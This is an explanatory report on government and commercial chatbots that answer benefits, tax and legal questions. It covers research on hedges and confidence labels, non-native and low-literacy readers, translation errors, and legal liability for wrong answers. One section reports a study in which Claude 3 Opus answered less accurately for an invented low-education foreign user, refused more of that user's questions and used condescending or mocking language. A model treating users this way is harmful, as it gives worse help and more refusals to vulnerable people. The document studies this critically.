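| AI with hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" | 75% | 73% |
| AI with hedges such as "It's not clear, but" | 78% | 68% |

First-person hedges raised accuracy by nine points, although Kim and colleagues had placed them at random, as often on right answers as on wrong ones. The hedges therefore couldn't show people which answers to doubt. They probably helped by prompting people to check other sources. People in the first-person group reported using their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

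Random hedges would be much less useful on a more accurate chatbot, so its hedges would need to be better targeted at wrong answers. In an exploratory analysis of the first-person group, a hedge raised people's accuracy from 44% to 52% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 92% to 89% when the AI was right. If those effects held for other chatbots, a random hedge would have no net effect on readers' accuracy when the chatbot was right about 74% of the time, and would lower it by about two points when the chatbot was right 90% of the time.

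The experiment is weaker evidence for writing "I'm not sure" instead of "It's not clear" than people often assume. Only the first-person hedges improved accuracy significantly over no hedges, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of hedge. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system, which gives a company a commercial reason to leave them out.

More detailed signals of doubt don't necessarily make people more careful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people similar medical questions, with links and a web search tool. Some saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, others saw a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, and others saw the doubtful words highlighted. A control group saw no scores.

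Highlighted words made people agree with the AI more. The diagram made them check outside sources less, perhaps because studying it felt like checking. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The study doesn't isolate the effect of detail, since each display used a different method to calculate uncertainty, and the model was often overconfident when it was wrong.

Links to sources can have a similar effect. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites an experiment in which citations increased trust even when they only weakly supported the answer. The link in MyCity's answer about tips also gave only weak support.

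### Confidence labels and disclaimers

The largest of these experiments found much smaller effects. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) showed each of 5,151 American adults one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers came with a label for high or low confidence, a percentage (85% or 30%), or sources with a sentence such as "Not many sources list these same instructions" and advice to double-check.

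On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers at 3.62. Their ratings of correct and incorrect answers differed by about the same amount. The confidence signals may have had so little effect because people had nothing at stake and each saw only one answer, so they couldn't compare a confident answer with a doubtful one. Someone who asks a government chatbot a single question is in a similar position, except that they have something to lose.

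In the researchers' first interviews, eight people disagreed about what "confidence" meant. Some took 85% to be the chance that the answer was right, and others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer ("you double-checked, you verified"). A reader who believed that would check answers less often than the number warrants.

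In Warren and colleagues' separate survey of 1,000 AI users, 77% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about a legal matter, nearly as many as said so about health matters. But asking the chatbot for its confidence was among their least common ways of checking an answer.

The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research organisation, came close to testing a disclaimer on government websites in an experiment it published in early 2024. About 5,000 UK adults used official web pages to answer questions about a rent dispute and a child's constipation. A control group had only the web pages, and four other groups also had a chatbot. Two of the chatbots filled the top of the page and differed mainly in their first message. One of these messages explained how the chatbot worked and the limits of AI advice.

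BIT's article doesn't show how the message affected trust, because it combines those two groups into a single figure for everyone with access to a chatbot. Among them, 63% trusted AI in general, compared with 56% of the control group. The chatbot groups were also slightly less accurate and took longer, although a review of the conversations found no inaccurate answers from the chatbot. BIT suspects that the chatbot was a distraction, since the task only required people to find facts on a short page. On average, 40% of those with a chatbot used it.

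The evidence on disclaimers is mixed. BIT notes that people in the government's early trial of a GOV.UK chatbot highly trusted its answers despite warnings about possible errors. But Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Metzger and colleagues in which disclaimers about a model's limits reduced excessive trust. A disclaimer can also become less effective if the chatbot contradicts it, as MyCity's chatbot did when it told reporters they could use it for professional advice.

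Doubt doesn't always change what people do. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reliance from trust, which is an attitude, and notes that people may also rely on a system to save time or effort. Someone with a deadline tomorrow who can't reach an adviser may act on an answer they don't fully believe, so a fall in reported trust is weak evidence that a warning has prevented mistakes.

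### Choosing words to fit the number

If hedges are to match a model's confidence, someone has to establish how sure "probably" sounds. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, built a system that does this in four steps:

1. It estimates the confidence that the original answer conveys, or uses one of the internal measures.
2. It corrects that number using earlier answers that are known to be right or wrong.
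3. It searches a list of hedges for those that convey roughly the corrected level of confidence.
4. A language model rewrites the answer with those hedges.

The list stores a range for each hedge as well as an average, because readers interpret the same phrase differently. The system improved calibration by up to 58% in tests on three sets of general questions with five families of models.

However, language models judged how confident each hedge sounded, so people may read the rewritten answers differently. The second step is like relabelling 90% as 70%. It can correct a system that is generally overconfident, but it can't make a poor signal better at identifying wrong answers. To try the method, an agency would need legal answers marked by experts, which GDS already collects when it tests GOV.UK Chat.

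### Three warnings for the same answer

GOV.UK Chat answered that someone with a £33,000 pension didn't have to repay the winter fuel payment. That answer is wrong for a pensioner who also has £3,000 in rental profit, and the chatbot could have warned her in several ways.

| Warning | Sample answer |
|---|---|
| Disclaimer | "No, you don't have to repay it. AI can make mistakes." |
| Vague hedge | "I'm not sure, but I don't think you have to repay it." |
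| Specific hedge | "Probably not, but I only know about your pension. Add up all your taxable income, including any rent. If the total is more than £35,000, you do have to repay." |

The disclaimer gives her no particular reason to check this answer, and the vague hedge doesn't show her what to check. With the specific hedge, she can add £3,000 to £33,000 and find the mistake herself without knowing tax law. The participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment doubted an answer about physics but didn't know enough physics to correct it.

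A hedge can also save readers a lot of checking if it separates wrong answers from right ones well. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong. If a disclaimer leads readers to check all 100, they find an error about one time in ten. If the system instead hedges on 20 answers, including seven of the 10 wrong ones, readers who check only those 20 find an error about one time in three. That hedging has an AUC of 0.78, about the same as GPT-4o's internal confidence on trivia.

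The other three wrong answers carry no hedge, and readers might trust those more than they would if no answers were hedged. Kim and colleagues' experiment gives little sign of this. People who saw hedges on some answers agreed with 80% to 85% of the unhedged ones, compared with 81% in the group that saw no hedges. But the experiment had only eight questions, and people who use a chatbot for months might learn to treat a missing hedge as a guarantee that the answer is right.

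These experiments have compared vague hedges with none, first-person with impersonal wording, and doubt about a whole answer with doubt about parts of it. None compared a disclaimer, a vague hedge and a specific hedge with each other. Warren and colleagues' advice to double-check came closest to a specific hedge, but it didn't identify the doubtful instruction. The diagram in Villavicencio and colleagues' study identified the doubtful step, but it gave readers numbers to study instead of something to do, and they checked less.

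The case for the specific hedge is therefore an inference from two results: hedges helped when people could look elsewhere, and they didn't improve decisions when people had only their own knowledge. The system must also identify which condition is in doubt, which it can't do from a single confidence score. A checklist of legal requirements, like the one SPEC uses for unemployment claims, is better suited to this. It would mark the pensioner's other income as unknown even if the model assigned a 95% probability to the answer being no.

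## Readers with limited schooling or limited command of the language

A specific hedge can help the pensioner with rental profit only if she can read it and do the sum. The participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments were all native English speakers, so the results don't show how well hedges work for people who read slowly or are still learning the language. Such readers may also get a different answer from a chatbot, because their writing can reveal their background.

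### Answers for users who seem less educated

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B by placing a short user self-introduction before multiple-choice questions. One invented user, Alexei, comes from a small Russian village, had little schooling and writes in broken English. Others included a Texan with little schooling and a neuroscientist from Boston. The test used 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions built around common misconceptions. The models are now several generations old.

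In one comparison, the researchers changed only the users' country and schooling. The table gives the share of science questions answered correctly, with refusals counted as failures.

| User described | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No introduction | 95.6% | 96.2% | 88.7% |
| American, high education | 94.1% | 95.4% | 67.4% |
| American, low education | 91.7% | 96.2% | 74.3% |
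| Iranian, high education | 94.8% | 96.0% | 77.0% |
| Iranian, low education | 69.3% | 95.4% | 66.0% |

Claude's score fell by 26 points when the user was introduced as an Iranian with little schooling, but by only four when the user was introduced as an American with little schooling. GPT-4's score hardly changed. Llama did much worse with any introduction, even that of the highly educated American, so the extra text itself may have lowered its score. Results were more consistent on the misconception questions, which all three models answered significantly less accurately for less educated users and for non-native speakers in the main experiment.

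Claude also refused 10.9% of questions from foreign users with little schooling, compared with 3.6% when the question came without an introduction. The other two models showed no such increase. In one refusal, Claude described the question's terminology as "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". The researchers found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 44% of the Claude responses to less educated users that they reviewed.

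Few people introduce themselves as Alexei does, and the researchers acknowledge that their invented users were caricatures. None of the questions tested legal advice. The design is more realistic for chatbots that remember personal details from earlier conversations, which was one reason the researchers were concerned.

Later studies used more natural signals, with mixed results. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared stating an identity with suggesting it through dialect. They had two open models complete sentences from Wikipedia. Users either described themselves as Black, Singaporean or White, or wrote their instruction in African American, Singaporean or standard American English. Stating an identity led to more refusals, especially for Black users, while the two dialects reduced refusals almost to zero. The penalty in the earlier study may therefore have come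 partly from the self-description. However, Haq and Saldías did not vary schooling, and the dialect appeared in only one sentence.

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested questions closer to benefits advice. They gave two models real conversations from a public dataset, followed by yes-or-no questions such as whether the user qualified for an American benefit. The right answer did not depend on the user's gender, but both models assigned a lower probability to "yes" on eligibility for women and non-binary people than for men. These differences may be too small to change the answer a user sees.

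*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) largely repeated this test with other models and recorded their actual answers. Where groups differed significantly on the benefits questions, the gap in "yes" answers between the most distinct groups averaged 2.5 percentage points and never exceeded 4.9. On legal questions, it averaged 0.75 points. Differences by education were among the smallest. Another model, Kimi K2.6, did no better than chance when asked to guess users' education from a conversation.

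These are averages over 50 questions, so they could hide a group getting more "yes" answers about one benefit and fewer about another. Neither study measured whether the answers were correct. Individual conversations affected the answers much more than group membership did, by up to 50 percentage points in some subjects, and the topic of a conversation predicted the answers better than the user's background did. Starting a new conversation before asking about a benefit might therefore help.

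How clearly a user writes a question can matter too. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a model translate real Chinese requests into English at four levels of skill for each of five features: content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics such as spelling. They then gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open models. Each one-level improvement in a feature was associated with a gain of 0.04 to 0.14 points in answer quality on a five-point scale, compared with about 0.21 points for a tenfold increase in model size. Moving from the lowest to the highest level on a single feature could therefore matter from about half as much to twice as much as a tenfold increase in size.

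In writing tasks such as emails and summaries, the models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes from the requests, but their answers tended to share the requests' weaknesses in organisation and vocabulary. Another language model graded the answers. In a legal question, poor wording could do more damage by hiding a fact the answer depends on. It can also disrupt the search for official pages. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which typing errors substantially reduced search accuracy, and the words "kid 5 year old" caused New York's chatbot to fail.

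### The wrong country's rules

People who find English difficult can often ask a chatbot in their own language, but the answer may then apply to another country. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short prompts about public rules, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", in English and in Chinese. No prompt named a country. The table combines the results for all seven models, first with no added instructions and then with an instruction to give a single answer.

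| Rules in the answer | English | Chinese | English, single answer | Chinese, single answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 24% | 1% | 75% | 2% |
| China | 4% | 51% | 1% | 53% |
| Another single country or region | 1% | 0% | 16% | 1% |
| Several countries | 46% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| General principles only | 25% | 36% | 8% | 43% |

A worker in New York who asks in Chinese about unemployment insurance could therefore easily get China's rules. All seven models, four American and three Chinese, were more likely to give China's rules when the question was in Chinese. Asking in English doesn't protect everyone, since without the added instruction to give a single answer, only about 1% of English prompts produced the rules of a single place other than the United States or China. That instruction made the problem worse, which is a risk for developers who want short, direct answers.

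The prompts were short phrases, whereas real questions often contain clues to the user's location, such as the name of a city or agency. The pattern may also differ in other languages. Wang and Suresh recommend that a chatbot ask where the user is, or start its answer by stating which country's rules it covers. A chatbot that searches only one government's pages should mostly avoid confusing countries, though it may still confuse regions within the country.

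### Confident wording in five languages

An answer about the right country can still sound more certain in one language than in another. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models from July 2024, all now old. The models answered the same 7,494 exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. The researchers gave them example answers containing phrases such as "I think it's", so that each model would express confidence in words. Paid raters judged how certain GPT-4o's phrases sounded, and software trained on those ratings judged Llama's.

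In a second experiment, the researchers recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. For each question, they saw only the opening words of an AI's answer, then chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer themselves. The table combines GPT-4o's results with the readers' choices.

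| Language | GPT-4o's overall accuracy | Strongly worded answers that were wrong | Readers' reliance on strong wording | Risk of relying on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81% | 11% | 66% | 7.5% |
| French | 76% | 16% | 55% | 8.7% |
| German | 78% | 15% | 62% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 77% | 15% | 79% | 11.7% |
| Mandarin | 76% | 18% | Not tested | Not tested |

GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% of the time in Mandarin. Strong wording was also more common in Mandarin, appearing in 80% of answers compared with 42% in English. Users would therefore have seen a larger gap than the difference in error rates alone, with about 14% of all Mandarin answers both strongly worded and wrong, compared with about 5% in English. The smaller Llama model was much worse. In German, 77% of its strongly worded answers were wrong, about what random guessing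 would produce with four options.

The last column is the product of the two before it, so it applies only to strongly worded answers. It doesn't show that Japanese readers would be misled most often overall, because 59% of GPT-4o's Japanese answers used weak wording such as "I think". But the same people relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English, probably because such phrases are routine in Japanese and convey less doubt. A developer who translates an English hedge word for word may therefore weaken the warning.

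Rathi and colleagues left Mandarin out of the second experiment because the models produced too few phrases expressing weak confidence in it. They note that people tend to rely even more on answers with no confidence phrase than on strongly worded ones. Chatbots seldom add such phrases unless asked, so the bare "no" about the winter fuel payment may be as persuasive as "definitely not".

The bilingual readers all reported advanced proficiency. Their choices show how hedges differ between languages, but not what happens when someone only partly understands the language of the answer.

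### "Probably", percentages and "unless"

Even fluent readers disagree about how certain a phrase sounds. Rathi and colleagues' three raters for each language had advanced proficiency and passed a screening test, but their agreement was only 0.45 for English and 0.26 for Mandarin, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. "Probably" therefore can't convey a precise level of confidence, and people with a smaller vocabulary may well disagree more.

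A percentage is precise but hard to interpret for people who struggle with numbers. In a 2006 experiment by Ellen Peters and colleagues, less numerate people judged a psychiatric patient less dangerous when told that 10% of similar patients would become violent than when told that 10 out of 100 would. The format made little difference to more numerate people. "This answer is wrong for about 1 person in 10" may therefore be a better warning than "90% confidence", although it doesn't help readers work out whether the answer is wrong for them.

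Specific hedges can also require arithmetic. A pensioner who finds it hard to total her taxable income needs the chatbot to ask about each kind of income and add up the amounts. It then has to explain the result in a way she can check, such as "Your pension and rent come to £36,000. The limit is £35,000."

"Unless" is difficult for a different reason: readers have to understand a result and then reverse it. "You can keep working unless the government refuses the extension" can become two sentences: "You can keep working while you wait. If the government says no, you must stop." This keeps the exception and states both results directly. The evidence for this approach comes mainly from research on sentence structure with fairly able readers, so an agency should still test it on people with limited literacy.

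### How translation changes a rule

Translation can cause the same errors as simplification, and readers who don't know the original language can't compare the two versions. The translations in this table are invented and shown in English.

| Original | Translated meaning | Who it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| "You may not work while you wait." | "You might not work while you wait." | An applicant who mistakes a ban for a prediction |
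| "You can get the grant unless your rent includes heating." | "You can get the grant if your rent includes heating." | Every tenant who otherwise qualifies |
| "You have Section 3C leave." | "You have a Section 3C holiday." | A worker who doesn't realise that this is permission to stay |
| "You have no recourse to public funds." | "You cannot get any help from the government." | A parent who thinks that a child can't attend a state school |

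Simplifying a legal rule can introduce errors by changing its legal force, reversing a condition or replacing an official term. In British immigration law, for example, "public funds" covers a list of benefits and housing help, but not state schooling. A literal translation of such a term may be wrong, and even a good paraphrase can leave the reader unable to recognise the term on a form. It is safer to explain the term in the reader's language and keep the English beside it.

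Errors in translating a user's own words can change the facts of their case. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026), a study of an AI language tool in emergency call centres, cites a press report, *AI Translation Is Jeopardizing Afghan Asylum Claims*, about a Pashto speaker who said in interviews that she had gone through an event alone. A translation tool had changed "I" to "we" in her written statement, and an American court rejected her claim because the two accounts didn't match. A chatbot answering a question about benefits could make a similar mistake by attributing one person's income or disability to the whole household.

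Models' abilities also vary between languages. In *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026), models consistently did better in Spanish and Italian than in English. The gap between widely used languages and those with little training data was larger for languages with non-Latin scripts. Many refugees read such languages, so a test in Spanish may be a poor guide to how well a chatbot would serve them.

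Outright refusals are now rare, at least on medical questions, though this is an improvement only if the answers are right. According to *HealMed* (2026), GPT-4o declined 1.5% of questions in Swahili and 2% in Zulu, but none in English. The newer GPT-5.4 declined 0.06% across nine languages, and Gemini 3 Flash declined none.

### An official chatbot in English only

GOV.UK Chat does not offer translation. According to Which?, this is because the government can't yet guarantee the accuracy of translated answers, and errors would damage the tool's reliability. The concern is reasonable, because people would probably trust an official translation more than one from a general app, and the chatbot's accuracy figures do not cover other languages.

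Charities object that the government's new AI chatbot excludes people who particularly need help. In Big Issue's *Government launches new AI chatbot*, Josephine McCartney of The Childhood Trust points out that people who speak English as a second language often need extra support to get benefits. Lizzie Cho, who runs the London charity Nova New Opportunities, expects the chatbot to suit people with higher literacy who already trust official systems. The chatbot also requires a fairly recent phone.

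Many people who need a translation will get one even if GOV.UK Chat doesn't offer it. Barking and Dagenham Council in London directs residents to Google Translate in languages including Romanian, Bengali and Yoruba, but disclaims responsibility for its errors. Someone could use Google Translate to put a question into English, paste it into GOV.UK Chat and translate the answer back. Either translation could change a condition. Leaving translation out of the chatbot keeps such errors out of its accuracy figures, but users are safer only if they turn to something more reliable, such as a bilingual adviser.

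Having professionals translate everything is unrealistic. Vieira (2024), in *Uses of AI Translation in Public Services*, accepts this but calls for protected funding for skilled linguists where mistakes would be serious. GOV.UK's guidance for its own publishers, *Consider translations*, leaves each organisation to make most decisions using evidence that users need a translation. The same approach could work for a chatbot. GDS could start with the questions immigrants ask most, have professionals translate a fixed set of answers and test whether readers understand them. It would then know the error rate of those translations, whereas nobody measures the errors people get when they translate the answers themselves.

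### Easy language

Translation doesn't help people who have difficulty reading in any language. For them, Germany has developed *Leichte Sprache*, its form of easy language. The usual rules call for one statement per sentence, common words, explanations of difficult terms and helpful pictures. People with learning difficulties check the text before publication. The invented rule about heating grants could become:

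> Do you rent your home?
>
> Do you have a dependent child?
>
> Do you pay for heating on top of your rent?
>
> Did you say yes to all 3 questions?
>
> Then you can ask the council for money for heating.
>
> Send the form by 31 March.
>
> The council will decide. You might not get the money.

The exception is now a question, so readers no longer have to reverse a result. The text still needs an explanation of "dependent child", and it now wrongly excludes a tenant who heats the flat with free firewood. Some common advice is also risky for legal text. German guidelines suggest replacing large numbers and percentages with words such as "many" or "few", which would make an income limit useless.

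Under section 11 of Germany's Disability Equality Act, people with intellectual or psychological disabilities can ask federal authorities to explain official decisions and forms in simple terms, and in *Leichte Sprache* (easy language) if that isn't enough. The explanation accompanies the official decision but doesn't replace it. Translation can alter a rule's legal force. Section 11 says that authorities "sollen" provide these explanations. The obvious English translation is "should", which sounds like advice, but in German administrative law *sollen* generally creates a duty that allows exceptions in unusual cases.

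A right to easy language doesn't guarantee that readers will understand the text. Färber and colleagues cite an estimate that 10 to 17 million people in Germany have difficulty reading, including people with learning disabilities, people with dyslexia and refugees. One text is unlikely to suit all of them, and short sentences may not be enough for someone who can't tell whether a child counts as dependent. A useful test would be to ask people from each group what they would do after reading it, such as whether they would apply and by what date.

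### Voice services

People who cannot read need a spoken answer. Jugalbandi, a chatbot launched in India in 2023, takes voice or text messages on WhatsApp and answers questions about government programmes. Microsoft, which supported the project, reported that year that it covered 171 programmes and worked in 10 of India's 22 official languages. A spoken question goes through several steps:

1. Speech recognition turns the message into text.
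2. Software translates the text into English.
3. The chatbot searches for the relevant programme and writes an answer.
4. Software translates the answer into the user's language.
5. A synthetic voice reads it aloud.

Each step between the legal rule and the message the user hears can lose a condition. If each of five steps kept all the conditions 97% of the time, and the errors were independent, the final message would be complete only about 86% of the time. These figures are invented, but they show why testing the written English answer isn't enough. Someone who speaks the user's language needs to listen to the final message and compare it with the rule.

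Listening also makes long answers harder to use. Jurors understood instructions better when they could read along, which people who can't read can't do. A listener can replay a voice message, but has to find the part about the deadline by ear. Short exchanges suit speech better. The service can ask one question at a time and repeat the important facts before it answers, as in "Your mother is 72 and lives with you. Is that right?" The user can then catch an error from the first two steps, which checking the answer against the official page later would not reveal.

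## Who bears the loss when the explanation is wrong

If nobody catches an error in time, the loss could fall on the user, the agency that gave the answer or the company that built the tool. Who bears it affects how careful a provider is and whether it is willing to answer at all.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company earns $1 for each answer from its legal chatbot. A right answer is worth $20 to the user, a wrong one costs the user $200, and two answers in 100 are wrong. Users together gain $1,560 from 100 answers (98 × $20 − 2 × $200). But if the company had to cover their losses, it would pay out $400 and earn $100, so it would do better to refuse to answer. If users bear the losses, the company will keep answering, but it has little financial reason to spend $50 to prevent one of the two errors, even though that would save a user $200.

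Hedges and disclaimers therefore have a second function besides informing readers, because they can help decide who pays.

### Wrong advice from an American agency

Charles Richmond, a navy welder who had retired because of poor eyesight, wanted to know how much he could earn as a school bus driver without losing his disability pension. Until 1982, pensioners lost the pension only if they earned at least 80% of their old job's current pay two years in a row. Congress then reduced the two years to one. A navy personnel specialist told Richmond the old rule and gave him an official form that also stated it. He worked overtime in 1986, earned $19,936, and lost six months of his pension, worth $3,993.

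Richmond argued *estoppel*, a doctrine that stops people from going back on a statement after someone else has reasonably relied on it and suffered as a result. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected his claim. The majority reasoned that under the Constitution, money can leave the Treasury only as Congress has authorised, and Congress had not authorised a pension for someone over the limit. It added that allowing such claims would let officials change the law by misdescribing it. Justice Marshall dissented. He thought fairness favoured Richmond, who had asked the right questions and relied on an official publication.

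In *Heckler v. Community Health Services* (1984), the US Supreme Court ruled that a non-profit home health care provider could not keep $71,480 in Medicare overpayments on the grounds that it had followed wrong advice. The provider had asked the insurance company that handled its Medicare claims whether it could claim certain salaries that another federal programme was already paying, and the insurer had said yes. The court reasoned that people who deal with the government must know the law, and that the provider knew the insurer had no power to settle questions of policy.

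The advice in *Heckler* was also oral. The Supreme Court gave more weight to written advice because its author has to think about it and others can review it. A chatbot's answer is written, so the user can prove what it was, but no official thought about it or reviewed it before the user saw it.

According to the Department of Justice's *Civil Resource Manual 209. Estoppel*, the Supreme Court has never upheld estoppel against the federal government, though it has left open whether serious misconduct by officials could justify it. People have a better chance if the agency had a legal duty to inform them. The Federal Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in 2005 that an agency's failure to give a required notice of a deadline may excuse a late filing, and that *Richmond* doesn't change this.

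Congress can also provide a remedy. One Social Security claimant lost 12 months of benefits because an official gave her wrong information about her eligibility and she failed to apply in time. The Supreme Court refused to help her, but in 1989 Congress changed the law for later claimants. If the agency's misinformation stops someone from applying, the agency now treats them as having applied on the day they received the misinformation, or on the day they became eligible if that was later.

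### Protection from tax penalties

Someone who claims a deduction wrongly may owe a penalty as well as the tax and interest. Suppose a taxpayer follows the Interactive Tax Assistant's answer on MBA costs and deducts $10,000, and the IRS later rejects the deduction. At a 22% tax rate, she would owe $2,200 in tax. The usual penalty for an inaccurate return, 20% of the underpaid tax, would add $440.

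Defences against the penalty depend on what she relied on. The table summarises the position that Blank and Osofsky described in 2022.

| Source | Does it bind the IRS? | Does it help against the penalty? |
|---|---|---|
| Statutes, regulations and court decisions | Yes | Yes, if the taxpayer's position had a reasonable basis in them |
| A tax lawyer's written opinion | No | Yes, if relying on it was reasonable |
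| "Significant" IRS answers to frequently asked questions, mainly on new laws | No | Yes, since October 2021, if she relied on them reasonably and in good faith |
| IRS publications and the Interactive Tax Assistant | No | Rarely |
| Tax software | No | Courts have generally refused |

A taxpayer who used the Interactive Tax Assistant can still argue that she made an honest and reasonable mistake. She would need a complete record of the session to prove it, and few people would think to save one.

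### The argument about inequality

Blank and Osofsky argue that people without advisers lose whichever way the guidance errs. If it is too generous, the IRS can still reject the claim. If it is too strict, most people obey it. In May 2020 the IRS told families to return pandemic relief payments sent to people who had died. Several tax practitioners thought the statute allowed these payments, and the IRS itself had read the same wording that way in 2008. Within six months, people returned nearly 60,000 payments, worth more than $72 million.

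The IRS had also announced that prisoners couldn't have the payments, but they did better, winning a class action against it in 2020. They had free lawyers and enough in common to sue as a group, while most people who follow a doubtful answer have neither. A tax lawyer typically charges $200 to $400 an hour, so in the MBA example, 5.5 to 11 hours of advice would cost the full $2,200 that the deduction is worth.

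Blank and Osofsky propose different rules for two kinds of guidance. *Unilateral* guidance, such as an IRS publication, is the same for everyone. They would let taxpayers hold the IRS to it, as long as it doesn't conflict with formal law. *Bilateral* guidance, such as an answer from the Interactive Tax Assistant, depends on what the user enters. They would not let bilateral guidance bind the IRS, because users could enter false facts to get the answer they want, and similar taxpayers could end up with different tax bills. But they would let taxpayers who reasonably relied on either kind use it as a defence against penalties.

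The main objection to making agencies honour their mistakes is that they would give less advice. The majority in *Richmond* made this argument, adding that people of limited means would suffer most because they can least afford private advice. Blank and Osofsky reply that officials might instead be more careful. Neither side has much evidence. The agency still advises the public under the 1989 Social Security law, but this is only a partial test because the law covers only people who failed to apply.

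The proposal would also have a limited effect. It wouldn't have helped Richmond, because the outdated form contradicted the statute. It would help most where the law is silent or unclear. Chatbot answers depend on the user's question, so they would presumably count as bilateral and protect users only from penalties.

Penalty relief would still be worth having. In the MBA example, it would save the taxpayer $440 of the $2,640 she owes. It is also easier to defend than binding the agency, because the government still collects all the tax due and so has less reason to withdraw its guidance.

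### The British tax authority's six tests

British law gives somewhat more protection. If a public body leads someone to expect certain treatment, that person may have a *legitimate expectation* that the courts will enforce. But the internal manual of HMRC, the tax authority, starts from the rule that HMRC is not bound by its own advice if that advice is wrong in law. Page *ADML1300* of the manual lists six tests for exceptions, and a case must pass all of them.

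GOV.UK Chat told the pensioner with a £33,000 pension and £3,000 in rental profit that she didn't have to repay her winter fuel payment. HMRC wrote these tests for advice given to individual taxpayers, and it is unclear whether they cover a chatbot run by another department, but her position under them would be weak.

| HMRC's test | The pensioner's case |
|---|---|
| She made it plain that she wanted fully considered advice, and what it was for | No, she asked one short question |
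| She provided all the relevant information | No, she left out the rent |
| The advice was clear and without qualification | Doubtful, since a later line suggested checking her income |
| She acted on it | Yes, if she kept the money because of the answer |
| Applying the correct law would cause her real harm or loss | Doubtful, because she would have owed the money anyway |
| Holding her to the law would be so unfair as to be an abuse of power | Very unlikely |

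The second test is especially hard for lay users. The pensioner left out the rent because she didn't know it mattered, and she needed the chatbot to explain that it did.

In HMRC's manual, *ADML1605* states that incorrect advice will bind HMRC "only in exceptional circumstances". Even then, under *ADML2000*, the taxpayer is protected only for the past, and the correct rule normally applies from the date when someone pointed out the error.

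Taxpayers have sometimes won cases by relying on HMRC's published guidance. Tax Adviser's *Critical importance* describes a case in which a tribunal held HMRC to its guidance on when a company's card-handling services were exempt from VAT. But in a case reported in Pinsent Masons' *Court says inaccurate guidance not binding because no proof of serious detriment*, the Court of Appeal let HMRC depart from its guidance because the taxpayer couldn't show that relying on it had caused serious harm.

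People with little money also find it hard to enforce these rights. *When HMRC Gives Wrong Advice* (Needham, 2025) explains that nobody can appeal to the tax tribunals on the ground that HMRC misled them. They have to complain to HMRC, then go to an independent adjudicator, and finally ask the High Court for a judicial review, which Needham calls "ruinously costly". Penalties are easier to fight. Tax Adviser reports that HMRC penalised Mark Beardwood after he relied on its incorrect guidance, and that he had to go to a tribunal to be cleared.

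### When a company's chatbot is wrong

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page stating that the airline didn't accept such requests after travel. Moffatt paid full fare, applied for the reduced fare within the week, and spent months arguing with the airline.

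In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. He also saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the website against another.

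The link to the correct page therefore did not protect Air Canada. But the decision doesn't settle what would have happened if the chatbot had told Moffatt to check every answer. To win, Moffatt had to show that relying on the chatbot was reasonable, and a prominent warning might have made that harder to show. Air Canada also claimed that its contract terms protected it, but lost that point because it didn't produce them. A company that does produce its terms might do better. Business Law Today notes that the tribunal isn't a court, and advises companies to warn consumers about their AI tools' limitations.

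Moffatt also had an advantage that many chatbot users lack, since the airline owned the chatbot, set the fare and took the money. Someone who asks a general assistant about a tax deduction is using a product from a company that neither sets the tax nor collects it. The accountancy firm RSM UK considers it unclear who is responsible when AI tax advice is wrong and what protection the provider gives. The government also gives no guarantee, under the *GOV.UK app terms and conditions*, that official content is accurate or complete when other companies' products reuse it.

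Tax-software companies often guarantee their calculations and may pay a penalty caused by an arithmetic error. This wouldn't help the taxpayer with the MBA, because her software would have done the sums correctly after she gave a legally wrong answer to a question she didn't understand. Blank and Osofsky report that the Tax Court has taken a similar view, calling tax software "only as good as the information one inputs into it".

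Rules against practising law without a licence give companies another reason to hold back. American states generally let anyone publish legal information but reserve advice on a particular person's case for lawyers. "SNAP households can deduct some medical costs for members aged 60 or over" is clearly information. "Your mother is 72, so you can deduct $15" is more useful but much closer to advice. A company that wants to avoid giving advice will avoid asking follow-up questions about the user's case, even though those questions prevent many errors.

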